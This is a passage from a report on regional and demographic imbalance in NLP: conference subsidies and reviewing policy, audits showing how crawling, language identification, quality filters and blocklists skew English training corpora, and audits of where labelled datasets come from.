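The 90% is probably a best case. It comes from people who had asked for help and then answered a survey, and the handbook does not give the number of respondents. It leaves out anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal or could not reach an embassy. The arrangement with the ministry was also unusual for an ACL conference and depended on a cooperative official.

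### Subsidies and the demand for them

The ACL's diversity and inclusion committees help people with fees, travel and childcare. For ACL 2025, the committee had $24,000, of which $20,000 came from the ACL and $4,000 from Apple, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025). It received 334 applications and made these awards:

| Award | Number |
|---|---|
| In-person registration waiver | 12 |
| Full or partial travel grant | 12 |
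| Fee for presenting a paper | 7 |
| ACL membership | 6 |
| Full or partial virtual registration waiver | 4 |
| Childcare subsidy | 1 |

That makes 42 awards, so even if each went to a different person, seven out of eight applicants received nothing. The budget was $72 per applicant, less than the $100 that EMNLP charged that year to present one paper virtually. With 5,000 or more people attending in person, a surcharge of less than $5 per ticket could have doubled the budget.

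The number of applicants, 334, is an imperfect measure of need. Some might have found the money elsewhere, and the ACL paid student volunteers' registration fees separately, but people who saw little chance of success may not have applied. The committee gave preference to applicants from low-income countries. Most winners were from South Asia, South-East Asia or Africa, were students or first-time attendees, or belonged to under-represented groups. All the winners were presenting papers, so the money did little for researchers who had yet to publish. Some winners were still having trouble with their visas when the committee wrote its report.

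A separate scheme offered virtual registration to non-authors. It received only 46 applications and made 23 awards: 11 full waivers and 12 partial waivers. (In the ACL's *2025Q3 Reports*, its equity director puts the number of full waivers at 13.) Three people with partial waivers declined because they could not afford the rest of the fee, and five others did not respond or did not use the award, so at most 15 people benefited. NAACL 2025 made nine awards from 17 applications.

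These small numbers are surprising because ACL's *Diversity and Inclusion Chair* handbook says that virtual subsidies have no quota or funding cap as long as ACL's executive committee approves the list. An extra virtual participant costs far less than an extra person at the venue. Trying full waivers for all 46 applicants would have cost little and avoided offering discounts to people who could not pay the rest.

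Sponsors have become harder to find. Pranav and colleagues found that the annual meeting had eight diversity sponsors in 2022 but only one each in 2024 and 2025. The committee for ACL 2025 invited companies to support individual researchers for $500 each, and none did. Storks, one of the three researchers behind the findings, also served on that committee. The three want these committees to have a say before the ACL settles budgets and venues. In Vienna, for example, the venue could have provided childcare for a limited number of participants, but the ACL's executive team decided against it.

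The *Call for Diversity & Inclusion Subsidies* for EACL 2026 offered help with registration, travel, caregiving and internet access, but the organisers later announced that they had allocated all the funds. Applicants also had to work out which committee to apply to, because three committees gave out grants under different rules. Student volunteers could get their registration and membership fees paid but not their travel, while the student workshop paid for travel only for students whose papers it had accepted.

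### The reviewing policy of October 2026

Papers must be reviewed before their authors can present them. Most of the ACL's main conferences share ACL Rolling Review, in which authors submit a paper to a central pool of reviewers and then take the reviews to a conference. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reported that submissions had far outgrown this pool. The last two rows of the table show how many reviews each person would write if the work were shared equally.

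| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 |
| Reviews per person, with three per paper | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reviews per person, with two per paper | 2.4 | 3.2 |

In May, the organisers coped by accepting less experienced reviewers and giving more work to authors with several submissions. From October, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) guarantees a paper a review only if its authors name a qualified person to review other papers or oversee their reviews. One person can do this for at most two submissions, which may mean writing up to ten reviews.

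Authors without a qualified colleague can nominate a reviewer from outside the team, who must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a top conference. Otherwise the paper enters a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity, and if it is not selected, ACL Rolling Review rejects it without a review. If a nominated reviewer has an emergency and cannot find a qualified replacement, the organisers reject the paper. The policy also limits each author to 20 submissions per cycle, with no more than five as first author.

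The main argument for the policy is that reviewing is unpaid work that many authors were leaving to others. Authors with no available publication record had sent 38% of the May submissions, about 6,500 papers. ACL Rolling Review had required at least one author of each paper to volunteer since April 2024, but its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* described large laboratories that avoided their share by naming the same senior researcher for all their papers. The limit of two papers per person prevents this.

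Newcomers could object that they cannot qualify as reviewers until they have published, and now cannot count on a review unless they know someone who qualifies. ACL Rolling Review considered allowing each newcomer one submission without supplying a reviewer. It decided against this because most people whose papers had supplied no reviewer were submitting only one paper, so the exemption would have restored most of the load. That is a good practical reason, but it also means that the lottery mainly affects people trying to publish a single paper. The organisers mention cases of outright spam, but in their June letter they had blamed the overload on too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers".

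The announcement does not break down the 38% by country, so the effect on different regions is uncertain. A first-time author at Carnegie Mellon can probably find a qualified reviewer in their own department, but a first-time author in a country with few NLP researchers may have to persuade a stranger abroad to vouch for the paper and take on up to five reviews. The policy could widen the gaps in authorship, although many of the newcomers may be in countries that already publish a lot.

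Personal connections may already help some authors. Pranav and colleagues analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers. For papers from the 50 institutions that publish the most, reviewers who said they knew who the authors were gave an average score of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 from reviewers who did not. There was no significant difference for other institutions. The researchers argue that quality cannot explain this because all the papers had been good enough to accept, but accepted papers still vary in quality, and reviewers may be more likely to recognise who wrote the best ones.

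ACL Rolling Review has tried to soften the policy. It broadened the qualifications for reviewers in August 2026, and it plans to match newcomers with mentors and let experienced assistant reviewers become fully qualified. The first cycle under the new rules runs from 12 October to 20 December 2026, according to ACL Rolling Review's calendar, so it is too early to know how newcomers fare.

Another approach is to make reviewing easier. Ehud Reiter, in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?*, suggests using two reviewers per paper instead of three, dropping most of the correspondence between authors and reviewers, and abolishing the distinction between main and Findings papers. Reiter is concerned with the survival of the reviewing system rather than geography, but the changes would also help newcomers. Using two reviews per paper would have brought the workload in May below the actual workload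 in January without turning anyone away. Reviews would be less reliable, and more weak papers would probably get through. Reiter accepts this, partly because some of the most influential papers did not stand out to reviewers at the time.

### Regional conferences, virtual attendance and mentoring

In principle, the conferences of the ACL's regional chapters offer shorter trips and a better chance to meet nearby colleagues. Przybyła and Shardlow's results for EACL partly support this, but they also found that emissions per paper at regional conferences were approaching those at international ones, as people increasingly treated the two alike. Smaller local conferences, such as those for the Nordic countries or Taiwan, produced about a quarter of the emissions per paper and are cheaper to reach, though publishing there may help an author's career less.

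Virtual attendance removes the need for a visa and a flight, and many authors use it. ACL 2026 had 752 virtual papers. Some meetings still discourage it. SIGDIAL, a smaller conference on dialogue, allowed virtual presentation in 2026 only for reasons beyond the presenter's control, such as a visa refusal, and charged the full in-person rate.

Whether virtual attendance brings in people from more countries is less clear. Przybyła and Shardlow left the online conferences of 2020 out of their comparison because authors often did not know the format when they submitted. They found that journals, which require no travel, had less diverse authors than many in-person conferences. This suggests that travel is not the only barrier, though the evidence is indirect because journals differ from conferences in many other ways. Virtual participants also miss much of the informal contact that leads to jobs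 and joint papers.

More figures are available on demand for mentoring than on its results. The student workshop's organisers reported in ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* that 75 students asked for a mentor before submitting to the workshop at ACL 2025, which received 323 valid submissions. To judge whether mentoring worked, one would want to know how many of the 75 went on to publish, compared with similar students who had no mentor.

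EquiCL, an ACL group that tries to coordinate diversity efforts, elected its first president and secretary in December 2024. In its own entry in ACL's *2025Q3 Reports*, it listed contacts with 12 groups for under-represented researchers and 41 diversity officers, eight of whom had agreed to join. It had also agreed to sponsor two workshops, Widening NLP, which supports under-represented researchers, and EthioNLP, which focuses on Ethiopian languages. The entry does not report whether these efforts have helped anyone to publish or attend.

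The most relevant result, cited by Pranav and colleagues, comes from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference outside the ACL. In an experiment there, mentoring junior reviewers made them more engaged and improved their reviews. The experiment did not test whether mentoring helps authors in under-represented regions. But under the new policy, a researcher who qualifies as a reviewer can secure reviews for two papers per cycle, so training reviewers in those regions could help their colleagues avoid the lottery.

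## Audits of the web text that models learn from

Journalists, shopkeepers, bloggers and forum users write much of the text used to train language models. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, collects this text. Other software then identifies which pages are in English, and filters discard pages that look badly written or offensive. Researchers audit this process by examining the finished corpus or by running one of the filters on text whose origin they know.

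### Who is online and writes in English

The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, reported in 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The figure was 85% in urban areas and 58% in rural areas. People in villages in low-income countries are therefore unlikely to appear in a web corpus, however it is filtered.

Many internet users publish little. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a fairly small group writes most of it and few editors live in rural areas, according to research cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). Seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are US presidents, and another is Queen Victoria.

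People who speak several languages also choose which one to publish in. *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) compared web pages with Twitter posts country by country and found that English had a larger share of the web pages than of the posts. A company in Dhaka, for example, might have an English website while its staff post in Bengali.

### What the crawler collects

Most public web corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes an archive of 2 to 3 billion web addresses about once a month. It also publishes counts of pages, websites and languages, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that these describe the archive and do not model what the crawler is sampling.

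*Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) found that about 45% of the documents in the releases it studied were in English. It suggests two reasons besides the number of English speakers. The internet became popular earlier in English-speaking countries, and the crawler runs from the United States, so websites that choose a language by the visitor's location may send it their English pages. A Lisbon hotel's website, for example, might be archived only in English. This would make the archive less multilingual while adding pages from non-English-speaking countries to its English text.

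### Finding out where a page comes from

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. C4 has 365 million English documents and 156 billion tokens, and the audit was one of the first of a corpus that large. To estimate which countries the pages came from, the team looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages.

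Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations, and the paper gives their figures as percentages of the American count. These percentages are easy to misread as shares of the corpus, so the table converts them to actual shares.

| Server location | Pages as a percentage of the US count | Approximate share of C4 | Approximate pages in the sample |
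|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 51.3% | 89,800 |
| India | 3.4% | 1.7% | 3,050 |
| Philippines | 0.1% | 0.05% | 90 |
| Pakistan | 0.06% | 0.03% | 54 |
| Nigeria | 0.03% | 0.015% | 27 |

A server's location does not reliably show where a writer lives. If a Lagos newspaper rents space in a Virginia data centre, all its articles count as American. Some websites also keep copies in several countries, so the recorded location can depend on where the researcher is. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Nigeria's count of 27 pages may reflect its hosting industry more than how much Nigerians write.

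Different clues to a page's region often disagree. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used clues in web addresses to assign regions to pages in two newer corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. It then compared samples of these labels with the server's country and with the region that each page declares in its code. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the server's country only 22% of the time and the declared region 41% of the time. All three agreed for 9% of pages.

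Using web addresses to identify a document's region introduces its own bias. British English is the largest regional group in *FineWeb-CLaR*, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of American English. This is probably because many British websites use ".uk", while most American ones use ".com", which doesn't indicate a country. Al Ghussin and colleagues could not assign any region to 74% of the 30.9 billion documents.

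*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) located websites using what their owners say about themselves. The team collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, used software to pick out the place names, and assigned each website to the country it mentioned most. This located 63% of the websites, whereas country-specific web addresses would have located only 10%. When the team checked 200 pages by hand, about 79% of the websites with a country came from the one they mentioned most.

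Most of the websites were from the United States or Britain, followed by India, Canada, Australia, China, Germany, New Zealand, Italy and South Africa. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, ranked above Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. The ranking did not use server locations, so foreign hosting cannot be the only reason those three countries had so few pages in C4. However, the method favours businesses. Three-quarters of the websites belonged to organisations, and a forum user without a website would not appear.

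### Comparing web text with populations

Dunn compared web text with population figures worldwide. The corpus came from 147 billion Common Crawl pages and contained 423 billion words in 148 languages. Dunn assigned pages to countries by their web addresses, so a ".ca" page counted as Canadian. Pages with ".com" and other addresses that don't indicate a country were left out. For comparison, Dunn collected 8 billion words of Twitter posts from within 50 km of 10,000 cities. The table shows six of Dunn's 16 regions, with all languages combined.

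| Region | Web corpus, earlier version | Web corpus, 2020 version | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 14.6% | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 27.3% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| North America | 1.4% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| East Asia | 13.2% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| South Asia | 2.7% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, excluding southern Africa | 2.6% | 1.4% | 7.1% |

In the 2020 version, the representation ratio is about 5.9 for Western Europe, which has 5.7% of the world's people, and roughly 0.14 for South Asia, which has about a quarter.

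The regional shares call for caution because they differ greatly between the two versions. Dunn capped the number of pages from each country to keep the corpus manageable, and the 2020 version had a higher cap. Western Europe's share more than doubled, partly because its countries had many more pages to add. Without a cap, the distribution would probably be even more uneven. North America's share is too low because leaving out ".com" removes most American websites.

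Dunn then tested how well United Nations statistics predict each country's word count. The correlation with population was 0.43 for the web and 0.34 for Twitter. Adjusting population for internet access and income per person raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.47. Dunn concludes that the three factors explain much of the bias, but a correlation of 0.57 means they account for only about a third of the variation between countries. The rest could come from the cap, the missing ".com" pages or differences in how much people publish.

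Twitter is not a neutral standard either. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) found that Twitter and web data represent different populations and that Twitter's users seemed wealthier. That difference had almost disappeared in Dunn's 2020 data, where the correlation with income per person was 0.25 for Twitter and 0.22 for the web.

For English, Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, cite earlier work by Dunn showing that large corpora over-represent the United States and Britain. Their own table for six mainly English-speaking countries gives Ireland, Canada and the United States about 25% each, Britain 23%, New Zealand 2% and Australia 0.5%. The researchers had already rebalanced the text to reduce the bias, so these shares do not show how much English each country has on the web.

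### What language identification accepts

The next step is to pick out the English pages. A 2005 paper called language identification "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky quoted this claim in the slides for their 2017 paper, *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, because the evidence for it came from ten European languages. They found that language identification software systematically missed multilingual people and speakers of minority dialects on Twitter. They trained a new system on more varied text, and when they used it to track health topics on Twitter, it found substantially more posts from under-represented populations.

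Some of the missed text comes from people who speak only English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used tweet locations and the demographics of those places to identify posts that resembled African American English. Language identification software did worse on these posts than on those associated with white speakers.

The language of most web pages is easier to identify than that of tweets, which are short and informal. Lucy and colleagues tested four language identification programs on web pages to see whose pages would be removed if a developer discarded those with the lowest English scores, generally the bottom tenth. Pages from Asia scored poorly on all four. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many East Asian websites are product catalogues, which score poorly wherever they come from. But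 Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers accounted for topic and page length.

Lucy and colleagues found two other explanations. Language-identification programs sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained many names of local people, places or products. Other pages were in two languages, such as an English text with a Chinese translation below it. Developers usually accept or reject a whole page, so they lose the English text too. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, which suggests that mixing languages matters more here than poverty.

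The true effect could be larger, because Lucy and colleagues began with pages that one of the four programs had already rated more likely than not to be English. Their study therefore excluded any English page that failed this first test. C4's developers used a much stricter threshold, keeping a page only if another of the programs gave it at least a 99% probability of being English.

### What quality filters discard

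Dodge and colleagues published C4 at three stages, which shows how much text each stage removed.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After cleaning, without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The cleaning rules removed nearly two-thirds of the documents. For example, they discarded lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Dodge and colleagues examined the effect on different groups only for the blocklist, not for these rules, which made the largest cut.

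OpenAI used a different kind of filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It trained a classifier on examples of "good" text from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and on ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their words, then scored new pages by how closely they resembled the good examples.

Gururangan and colleagues studied public substitutes for OpenAI's collections. In the substitute for the Reddit pages, the two largest sources were British, the BBC and *The Guardian*, followed by two American newspapers, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Authors in the book collection were most often American or British.

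Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers made a good test because the researchers could match each school to census data on its area. They compared the average scores of 968 schools, holding the other factors constant. The score is the filter's estimate of the probability that an article is high quality, and each of these changes raised it by about one percentage point:

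- an urban population share 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

These effects are small. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points below an otherwise similar school in an entirely urban one. The researchers say the factors combine to produce large differences between wealthy, urban areas and poor, rural ones, but together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

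Topic had a much stronger effect. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools did not account for topic, so rural students may have scored lower partly because they wrote more about school events and less about national politics. The filter would remove rural writing from the corpus either way, but if topic is the cause, it is responding to what rural students write about rather than to their English.

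The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources, so a high score did not mean that the text was accurate. The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

The school newspapers were all American, so the study did not test how the filter treats newspapers from other countries. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues partly address this gap by testing six quality filters, including a version of GPT-3's, on web pages from different regions. One filter was a set of rules that Google DeepMind used for its Gopher model, covering page length, repetition and common English words. It removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from North America and Northern Europe.

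Differences between occupations were often larger. When Lucy and colleagues removed the tenth of pages that the GPT-3 filter scored lowest, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and about 23% of estate agents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that use a trained model. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even on the same topics. The researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

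In quality filtering, a page's topic generally mattered more than its region, so the geographical skew in English corpora probably comes mainly from earlier steps. However, Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, while developers use several in a row, which could widen the gap between regions. If two filters each independently removed 30% of one region's pages and 26% of another's, 49% of the first region's pages would remain, compared with 55% of the second's. The researchers also note that removing a page is not always harmful, because some people don't want companies to train on their writing.

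### What blocklists discard

C4's developers removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The filter removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, so the discarded pages were much longer than average. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. The researchers read 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

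A model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on tweets estimated which variety of English each document used. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Some words on the list are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence.

This is the largest gap between groups at any of the filtering steps, but it does not explain why C4 contains so little African American English. Only 0.07% of documents were in that variety after the blocklist ran, and the 42% implies a share of about 0.11% before. Black Americans make up more than a tenth of the US population, so nearly all of the shortage already existed. Earlier filters may have caused some of it. Many Black Americans also write standard English on websites, and a model trained on tweets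 may fail to recognise African American English in longer texts.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found similar shortages of African American Language, their term for the variety, in 12 public corpora. It made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. They also judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to produce and might reinforce stereotypes. Removing the blocklist would therefore restore some missing text but would not guarantee that it represents the people who write it fairly.

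### Newer corpora and machine-written text

FineWeb is much larger than C4. Its English part has more than 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl archives dating from 2013 to 2025. Al Ghussin and colleagues searched it for 14 types of cultural content in each of 19 world regions and found at least 50 documents for every combination. An earlier analysis found nothing for the Caribbean because it used only about a fiftieth of the English text. The amount of content still differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

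Text from a country may not represent its people well. Al Ghussin and colleagues grouped pages by language and region, and in 34% of the groups they analysed, more than half the documents came from a single website. In 83 groups, every document did. These websites were typically multilingual portals or sites that publish machine translations in bulk. State media are another large source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, so a model could learn about a country largely from what its government publishes.

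Researchers can use spelling and vocabulary to study corpora without locating their pages. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "-ize" and "-ise" spellings, and counted both in six training corpora. American spellings had the larger share in all six, from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary differences, the American share ranged from 61% to 75%.

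These figures do not show that Americans wrote three-quarters of the text, because a German company may use American spelling and some British publishers prefer "-ize". But schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, so the British share is spread across those countries as well as Britain.

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 datasets of fine-tuning examples and preferred replies. American forms accounted for 76% of the matches overall. The share ranged from 65% in Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand, to 90% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which a language model largely wrote. This suggests that machine-written text might strengthen the American default, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. A fairer test would have people and models write answers to the same questions.

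According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), machine-written text tends to converge on the most common patterns, and the effect grows when each model is trained on the previous one's output. The paper cites evidence that training only on such text may at worst erase linguistic diversity, although mixing in enough human writing can limit the damage. Forms that are already rare, such as expressions from Nigerian English, would be among the first to disappear.

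Machine-written text also makes it harder to tell where a corpus comes from. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent website, and more than a tenth of its patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English. In many of these cases, the inventor may be Japanese or Chinese, but Google's translation software produced the English text.

### What companies do not disclose

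All these audits depend on corpora that researchers can download or rebuild. Companies generally do not release the data behind their leading models, and Lucy and colleagues found that the documentation for prominent commercial models often lacked the detail needed for this kind of study. Nayeem and Rafiei report some older figures, with English making up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and about 90% for Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. These figures do not show which countries the English came from.

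Without the data, outsiders cannot tell which filters a company used, how strictly it applied them, or how much text it bought or generated. Common Crawl is a plausible guide to the web pages a company started with, but not to the mixture it chose. The company might have corrected the skew by licensing Indian newspapers or increased it by buying American books. Testing the finished model cannot show which happened, because a gap in performance does not prove a gap in data. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty without releasing any text by publishing the estimated share of their English text from each country, before and after filtering, and explaining how they determined where the text came from.

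## Audits of labelled datasets and benchmarks

Labelled datasets are much smaller than web corpora, and most come with a paper on how researchers made them. Auditors have checked which countries a dataset covers by looking at the people and places its text mentions, the profiles of its writers, and the description in its paper. Benchmarks need the same scrutiny, because a system can score well on a test that hardly mentions most of the countries where people use the system.

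### Tracing the names in a dataset

Faisal and colleagues assumed that people mostly write and ask about things near them. If so, questions from Nigerian English speakers should often mention Nigerian politicians, cities and companies. Their method has four steps:

1. Software finds the named people, places and organisations in each sentence.
2. A program called mGENRE matches each name to an entry in Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. This step is known as entity linking.
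3. The entry supplies one or more countries. For a person, these are the countries of birth, death and citizenship, and for an organisation, the country of its headquarters. Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States because he was born in Ulm and died in Princeton.
4. The researchers compare the resulting countries with those where speakers of the language live.

They applied this method to four datasets for question answering, using the questions but not the passages that contain the answers.

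| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Share of names linked to English-speaking countries | Countries with no names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | Annotators' questions about Wikipedia passages | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi QA, English part | Annotators' questions, also based on Wikipedia | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | English questions about Wikipedia, translated into six languages | 53% | 80 |

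An unbalanced dataset can still have a high percentage in the third column, since questions that were all about Texas would score 100%. The ranking of countries is more informative. India came third in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD, while MLQA and the English part of TyDi QA contained almost no names from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Natural Questions also benefits from its size, because larger datasets usually mention more countries. It has 307,373 questions, more than twice as many as SQuAD.

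Faisal and colleagues then tested which characteristics of a country predict how often its names appear. The table shows how much of the variation between countries each characteristic explained when they tested the model on countries they had not used to fit it. The TyDi QA column averages all 11 of its languages.

| Factor | TyDi QA | MLQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 27% | 32% | 28% | 40% |
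| GDP | 51% | 56% | 52% | 54% |
| GDP per person | 18% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Distance from the language's speakers | 8% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| GDP and distance together | 55% | 58% | 55% | 55% |

The size of a country's economy was the best single predictor for every dataset, including Natural Questions, which the researchers consider an example of good representation. Adding distance contributed at most four percentage points. Distance may be a poor measure for English because English speakers live on every continent.

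GDP alone predicted the counts much better than population alone, which is evidence that the datasets do not reflect populations. The researchers also found that adding population to GDP and distance did not generally improve the predictions, and they call this further proof. This second argument is weak because a country's GDP is its population multiplied by its GDP per person, so GDP already includes much of the information about population.

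Software for finding names works poorly in many languages, so Faisal and colleagues tried giving the entity linker mGENRE whole sentences without marking the names. Its top result matched the one it gave with marked names 85% of the time for Hindi, but only 34% for Japanese and 10% for Amharic. The effect on country totals was smaller. In a Swahili dataset, the share of names from Swahili-speaking countries was 16.9% without marking and 15.3% with it. The test covered 19 languages, including Nigerian Pidgin but not English.

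A bigger problem for English is probably Wikidata, which the researchers suspect favours Western countries. A question about a Kenyan county governor with no Wikidata entry would not be counted, while one about the governor of Vermont would be. The method may therefore exaggerate the skew.

The names in a question also don't reliably show where the person asking it lives. If a student in Lagos asks about Arsenal, the question counts towards Britain's total, not Nigeria's. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that people everywhere may be interested in Western culture and politics, so some over-representation could reflect what users want to know.

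They also checked whether systems answered questions about some regions better than others. For Telugu, an Indian language, a system trained on SQuAD and machine translations of it scored 64 out of 100 on questions about Europe and 46 on those about Asia. A system trained on questions originally written in Telugu scored 77 for Europe and 78 for Asia. On English questions, by contrast, the SQuAD system scored higher for Asia (84) than for Europe (75) or the Americas (76). It scored only 60 on questions about Africa, but the test set was small and may have contained very few of them.

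### Locating the people who wrote the text

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 datasets for training hate speech detectors in eight languages. All the available datasets were in English in 2016, but by 2023 English accounted for 39%.

The team then tried to locate the people who posted tweets in nine of the English datasets. They used the tweet's location tag or, failing that, the place in the user's profile. Most of the people they could locate were in the United States or Britain. Both countries were overrepresented relative to all English speakers and to English-speaking users of Facebook and Instagram. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented on both baselines.

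Users' locations are more direct evidence than names in the text, but the team could determine them for only 50,116 posts, or 8% of those in the English datasets they surveyed. Other posts were not from Twitter, were no longer on it or had no usable location. Users in some countries may also be more willing to give their location.

Much of the skew comes from Twitter. Countries' shares of the hate speech data correlated at 0.99 with their shares of English-language Twitter users on one day in 2022. The researchers still found large gaps between the two sets of shares, which is possible because a few countries with very large shares can produce a high correlation even when the smaller shares match poorly.

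Dataset creators working in Arabic and Spanish often deliberately chose a country, such as Jordan or Chile, while those working in English almost never mentioned one. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets gave the origins of both the posts and the annotators, and these at least partly matched. None of the English datasets gave both.

The same word can be harmless in one country and hateful in another. One short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, so a hate-speech detector trained on British posts might remove innocent posts from Karachi. It might also miss abuse of the Fulani, an ethnic group frequently targeted by online hatred in Nigeria but not in Britain or the United States. Tonneau and colleagues did not test any detectors, so they did not measure how often such mistakes happen.

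### A catalogue of 13,462 datasets

Nwatu and colleagues took countries from the papers that introduce datasets, which let them cover far more datasets in AtlasNLP, the catalogue they released in August 2026.

They started with ACL Anthology records, 71,847 of which had an abstract. They used a classifier to select papers whose title and abstract supported the statement "This paper proposes a dataset", which left 20,277 candidates. They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to extract details such as the task, language and countries from the full papers, with supporting quotations where possible. This worked for 18,035 papers.

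Human reviewers checked 400 of these records at random and found that in 112 the paper had not contributed a dataset of its own, and in 187 the country was wrong. The model had assigned one dataset to the United States because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. The team tightened its rules and processed all 18,035 papers again with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. This removed 177 of the 187 wrong countries from the main analysis and left 13,462 records in the catalogue.

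Each record keeps the represented country separate from the producer country. A represented country is "explicit" if the paper directly connects the data or participants to it. It is "inferred" if the evidence is indirect but fairly specific, such as the use of Egyptian Arabic. The main results use only explicit countries, which appear in 2,447 records. A record about three countries counts once for each, so these records produce 4,421 associations between a dataset and a country.

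The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany account for 36.4% of the associations. Of the 197 countries, 121 have ten or fewer, including 39 that have none. Across 30 kinds of task, such as translation and summarisation, 79% of the possible combinations of country and task have no dataset.

The United States has 631 of the 4,421 associations (14.3%) and about 4.2% of the world's people, so its representation ratio is 14.3 ÷ 4.2, or 3.4. India has 233 associations (5.3%) and about 17.8% of the world's people, so its ratio is 0.3. The table adds three other countries, with approximate population shares.

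| Country | Associations | Share of associations | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 631 | 14.3% | 4.2% | 3.4 |
| China | 368 | 8.3% | 17.0% | 0.5 |
| India | 233 | 5.3% | 17.8% | 0.3 |
| France | 144 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Egypt | 58 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 |

Relative to population, the United States therefore has about 11 times as many datasets as India. These counts cover all languages, so they do not measure how much English data each country has. India's total includes datasets in Hindi and Tamil, and much of France's high ratio comes from datasets in French.

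The counts are also not weighted by dataset size, so a set of 500 sentences adds as much to a country's total as a set of a million. Datasets without an ACL paper are missing, and these may include some of the most widely used ones. Nwatu and colleagues also considered Hugging Face, a website with more than 900,000 datasets, but it has no field for the country a dataset represents, and more than 80% of its datasets do not specify a language or task.

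### English datasets with no country

The United States, Britain and India account for about half of the catalogue's English records with an explicit country, but these records are only a small part of the data.

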